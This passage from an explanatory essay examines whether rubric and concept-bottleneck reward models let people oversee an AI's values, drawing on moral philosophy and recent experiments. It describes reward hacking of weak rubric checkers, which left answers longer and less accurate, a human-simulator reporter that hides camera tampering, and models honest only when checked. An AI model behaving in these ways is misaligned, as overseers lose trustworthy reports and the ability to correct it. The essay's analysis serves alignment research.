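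The program repeatedly buys 320 labels, retrains the model and chooses again. The most successful rule picked the labels with the greatest expected information gain:

$$\text{gain} = H\big(\mathbb E_\theta[p_\theta]\big) - \mathbb E_\theta\big[H(p_\theta)\big]$$

Here θ is one version of the model that is plausible given the labels so far, p_θ is its probability that the first answer is better on the concept, and H is uncertainty in bits. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order.) If half of the plausible versions give a probability of 0.9 and half give 0.1, the average is 0.5, which has an uncertainty of one bit, while each version alone has 0.47 bits. The gain is the difference, 0.53 bits, because a label would help settle which versions are right. If every version gives 0.5, the gain is zero, as the two answers may be equally honest and another label won't change that.

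This rule raised concept accuracy faster than random choice did over five runs. Choosing the concepts with the highest variance made no significant difference, perhaps because variance doesn't separate the two cases. The choice of rule had little effect on accuracy in predicting which answer was preferred.

The experiment used no human ratings. GPT-4o supplied the concept labels, and Laguna and colleagues computed each preference label as a weighted sum of them, so the ten concepts are complete by construction, as the majority-voted attributes were for the birds. The experiment is therefore a fair test of how to acquire labels, but it doesn't test whether ten concepts can account for what people value.

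### A constitution as a rubric

By 2026, much of this work had moved to rubrics, lists of written criteria that a language model applies to each answer. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's constitution, a long published description of how its Claude models should behave, into 329 items, each with a definition and a scoring scale. For example, harsh feedback and overly soft feedback are separate items, so that a higher score always means more of one behaviour.

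The experiments used the 89 items that varied enough to matter. Each of three open models scored candidate answers on every item and ranked the answers with the constitution as a guide. The researchers then fitted weights so that the weighted sum of scores reproduced the rankings. To train a model under a given set of weights, they fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt.

Changing the weights changed behaviour in the intended direction. Rewarding conservative arguments more and liberal ones less made all three models give more conservative answers, even on political topics left out of training. A higher weight on helpfulness made answers both more helpful and more harmful, so a developer could use that weight to choose a balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. The weights' effects were not fully separate, since more weight on helpfulness also moved some models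 towards liberal answers.

The weights also revealed a mistake. For Google's Gemma model, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, so the reward encouraged flattery, which the constitution discourages. Gaebler and colleagues replaced that weight with a penalty. The trained models' ratings of a poem then depended less on whether the user had said they liked or disliked it. The same was true of arguments, which were absent from training. An ordinary reward model could contain the same incentive with nothing a developer could read or adjust.

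### Six premises

These systems support parts of a larger argument, which would run as follows.

1. People can list what matters to a decision.
2. People can label it.
3. Each unit carries only its concept.
4. The decision depends on nothing else.
5. Overseers read the units and correct them.
6. All this survives optimisation and new situations.

If all six premises hold, people can oversee the values on which the system acts. Meeting one premise can make others harder to meet. A longer list, for example, is more likely to be complete, but it takes more work to label, allows more leakage and takes longer to read.

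### Can anyone write the list?

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the moral philosopher W. D. Ross named only seven basic duties, among them keeping promises, repairing past wrongs and not harming others. Ross held that these duties can conflict and that no general rule settles which one prevails. The reward model ArmoRM similarly has a set of named objectives and a gate that weights them separately for each prompt. An overseer can read these weights, but the gate's output does not explain them.

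Other philosophers deny that anyone could write down what guides a good person. John McDowell argued in "Virtue and Reason" (1979) that no set of rules captures it. Jonathan Dancy argued in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) that the same feature can count in favour of one act and against another. For example, the pleasure an act gives is usually a reason to do it, but a torturer's pleasure makes the torture worse.

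ArmoRM can't represent this reversal. Its weights are never negative, so the gate can make an objective irrelevant but can't turn it into a fault. The model of Laguna and colleagues allows negative weights, but there too the weights depend only on the prompt and stay the same whatever the answer contains. A formula with an interaction does better:

$$R = \text{pleasure} - 2 \times \text{pleasure} \times \text{cruelty}$$

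One unit of pleasure adds 1 when cruelty is 0 and subtracts 1 when cruelty is 1. Dancy's examples therefore count against a plain weighted sum more than against listing itself. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge similarly argue in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that reasons which change direction are compatible with principles that specify when they do. A particularist like Dancy can reply that the list of such conditions never ends.

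In 2000, Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to the particularists that people learn to apply moral words to new cases from a limited number of examples, so the cases must share some pattern. This is a good argument that a machine could learn the pattern too, but it supports using an ordinary network more than a bottleneck, because a pattern can be learnable even if nobody can write it down as separate items.

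A more practical difficulty is that rubrics can put most of their weight on what an answer includes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) sorted 12,956 criteria from rubrics for medical and scientific questions. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, had 90.2% of the weight, while those that check that statements are true or that something is absent had only 8.6%. The paper points out that it is much easier to list what a good answer should include than all the ways an answer can mislead.

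Automatic selection doesn't remove the need for judgement either. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, choose concepts for an agent by a sensible test: a concept matters if dropping it would make the agent confuse situations that call for different actions. If ε is the largest difference in expected future reward between two situations that the chosen concepts can't tell apart, the agent loses at most

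$$\frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where γ is how much a reward keeps of its value for each step of delay. The guarantee is loose. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, no agent can earn more than 10 in total, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.05. More important for values, "future reward" means the reward the designers wrote. In Kangaroo, the method could drop the joey if the agent didn't need it to score points on the monkeys.

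### What the labels teach

Labelling works fairly well for properties that a rater can see in an answer. Mahmoud and colleagues compared three of the strongest language models with human graders in medicine and science, and found that the models agreed with the graders about as well as human graders had agreed with each other in earlier research.

The difficulty begins when the rater cannot observe the truth. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras will record and a planner that picks actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some plans would produce good footage by tampering with the cameras. The prediction model may represent the tampering in its activations, and the problem is how to train a system to report it.

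In the running example from research on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), a diamond sits on a pedestal. A second network, called the reporter, reads the prediction model's internal values and answers whether the diamond is still there. A concept unit named "diamond present" would do the same job. People label cases they understand, but two different reporters can fit those labels perfectly. A direct translator reports what the internal values imply about the diamond. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the other, a human simulator, which works out what the observations show and then infers what a person would conclude from them. If a robber takes the diamond and plays a film of it to the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

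A "harm avoidance" unit in a reward model may learn to detect answers that look harmless to raters, whether or not they are harmless. Collecting more labels from people can't separate the two, because a rater's label always matches what that rater believes. This makes the problem harder than that of two knee findings that always occur together in the training data, where a hospital can look for knees with spurs but no narrowing.

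One reply is that researchers can get labels another way, by staging a theft and recording where the diamond went. Gaebler and colleagues did something similar for sycophancy. Their grader compared an answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, so the score reflected a change in behaviour more than an impression of the text. Such labels help with any deception that people know how to stage, but the concern in *Eliciting latent knowledge* extends to tampering that nobody would recognise.

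The Alignment Research Center, which produced that report, offered prizes for training methods that would favour the direct translator. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. Its *ELK prize results* describes the main ideas and gives a counterexample to each.

Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the prediction model's inner values. A human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same, while a direct translator distinguishes a real diamond from a film of one. But a reporter could also vary its answers by using the inner values as random numbers to pick among the possible worlds that fit the footage. Other entrants proposed requiring the answers to be useful to a second AI, which would rule out random ones. Even then, a reporter could pass information to that AI through its word choice, much as a soft concept score can carry information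 in its decimals.

Another proposal required small changes in the world to produce small changes in the answers. Suppose a robber raises the screen in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until the movement fits between two frames. The human simulator reports a theft each time until the movement is too fast to see, then abruptly reports that all is well. The direct translator's answers hardly change. This would distinguish the two if similar situations produced similar internal states, but they may not, since a model that stored its beliefs as sentences could reverse one by adding the word "not".

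These counterexamples describe what could go wrong in the worst case and don't show that training would produce a human simulator. For one of the proposals, which compresses the prediction model's inner values, the group expected a mixture in practice, with direct translation in some places and imitation of people in others. So the problem doesn't refute the labelling premise in every case. Raters can see whether an answer insults the user, but they can't see whether a long plan will do harm after they stop watching, which is where oversight would be most valuable.

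### What else gets through

A rubric makes the third premise easier to satisfy than a learned score does, because each item has a written definition that can exclude some information altogether. Gaebler and colleagues tested this with job recommendations by adding gender stereotypes to the preference labels. Ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the models they trained. The rubric's item on discrimination measures whether the model treats comparable people differently, without recording which sex benefits, so the fitted reward could not directly favour stereotyped advice. With this reward, the share of stereotyped recommendations hardly changed as the researchers added more bias to the labels.

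Other items may still correlate with a stereotype, as Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge, and "helpfulness" in the painkiller example shows how much damage one correlation can do. The leakage experiments also give little reason to assume that a learned score contains only the information its name suggests. Espinosa Zarlenga's benign leakage would not strengthen the case for oversight, because it deliberately lets unnamed information influence the decision.

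The fourth premise fails in different ways for the reward model and the trained language model. A reward model can have a strict bottleneck, so that its score depends only on the listed items, but the trained language model has no such limit. Pong shows why this matters, since an agent that followed the ball could have earned the same points as one that followed the opponent's paddle. Similarly, a language model could learn to be honest, or to be honest only when someone might check, and if training never tested the difference, both would earn the same reward.

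A bottleneck in the language model itself would address this, but it can be strict only if the output is a narrow decision. Madsen and colleagues had to give Steerling a wide side channel to generate ordinary text.

### Reading and correcting

People correct concepts less reliably than researchers assume in simulations. In the studies with emails and sparrows, participants changed only a fifth to a third of the wrong values. A reward model makes better use of people's effort, because a developer can change a weight once and affect every answer used in training. The correction of Gemma's sycophancy weight is the best evidence so far that overseers can do this, although the people who corrected it had also built the system.

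There are too many scores for people to check them all. The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues sorted had about 26 criteria per prompt, and their medical training set had 12,519 prompts. Scoring one answer to each prompt would therefore take more than 320,000 verdicts, and training uses many answers per prompt. People can read the criteria and inspect a sample of verdicts, but for the rest they have to trust the model that applies the rubric.

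Even when people can read a model's weights, someone still has to choose which values it should have. Gaebler and colleagues could make a model more conservative or more liberal by changing two weights, but their method doesn't determine which change is right. Visible weights at least let other people see and dispute the choice.

### Under pressure

The effects of the changed weights carried over to new topics, which is some encouraging evidence for the sixth premise. But Gaebler and colleagues selected answers from fixed pools, which puts only mild pressure on their reward. Reinforcement learning lets a model search over many rounds for whatever scores well, and they leave open how the reward would hold up under that search.

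Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter language model in this way. A second model checked its answers against the rubric, and a panel of three stronger models, which took no part in training, judged the results. With a weak checker, the model learned to exploit the checker's mistakes. Early in the medical run, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria for which the model had just begun to get credit. By the end, it rejected 65%. With a strong checker, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak checker typically erred by giving credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion or merely touched on the right topic.

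Optimisation exposed gaps in the list of criteria even when the verdicts were mostly right. After training with the strong checker on medical questions, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The trained model's answers were longer and contained more false claims. Although every criterion was readable, an overseer who followed the rubric score would have seen steady improvement.

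Weighted sums also let easy criteria make up for failing a critical one, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains. Suppose that warning about a dangerous drug interaction has a weight of 4 and six minor criteria have a weight of 1 each. An answer with the warning and one minor point scores 5 out of 10, while an answer with all six minor points and no warning scores 6. One alternative the paper describes is to score a group of criteria as a single item that earns credit only if the answer meets all of them.

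Other remedies change the list during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of the rubric at every step, so that the model gains less from answering by template. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria in response to the model's errors while keeping their original purpose. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that such adaptive rubrics respond only to behaviour the model has already shown, and tries to find the loopholes before training. A rubric that keeps changing may be harder to exploit, but an overseer's approval of the first version does not cover later changes.

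An agent with a bottleneck faces a related danger. Raman and colleagues proved that even if every concept is right in nearly all situations, an adversary who chooses where the errors occur can make the two most different situations look identical. Random errors are unlikely to do this, but an agent that seeks out situations where a mistaken concept benefits it will encounter errors that are closer to adversarial than random.

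### Smaller claims that hold up

Finding one bad incentive is much easier than ruling out all of them. To catch the sycophancy weight, Gaebler and colleagues needed only one relevant item with reasonably accurate scores, and they could have found it even if the list had missed a hundred other behaviours. Such an audit can therefore work despite an incomplete list and a side channel, as long as nobody treats a clean result as evidence about behaviours the list leaves out.

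If unnamed information also affects the output, the named values still partly explain it, but a reader needs to know how much they contribute. Debot and Marra's score for reliance on a side channel is one way to measure this.

If the bottleneck's units learn from their labels only to predict what raters would believe, they are no longer useful as a check on deception. An overseer can still use them to estimate what a careful rater would think of each of a million answers, which helps when she is limited more by time than by knowledge.

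When optimisation makes the scores unreliable, developers can keep some of them out of training. The panel in the rubric experiments could reveal the decline partly because the language model was never trained on its verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require the panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers became once the rubric was hidden. This gap tracked the panel's rubric scores closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and under the weak checker it stopped shrinking at about the point where those scores peaked. Developers can use it to decide when to stop training, but it can't reveal a fault that the rubric doesn't cover.
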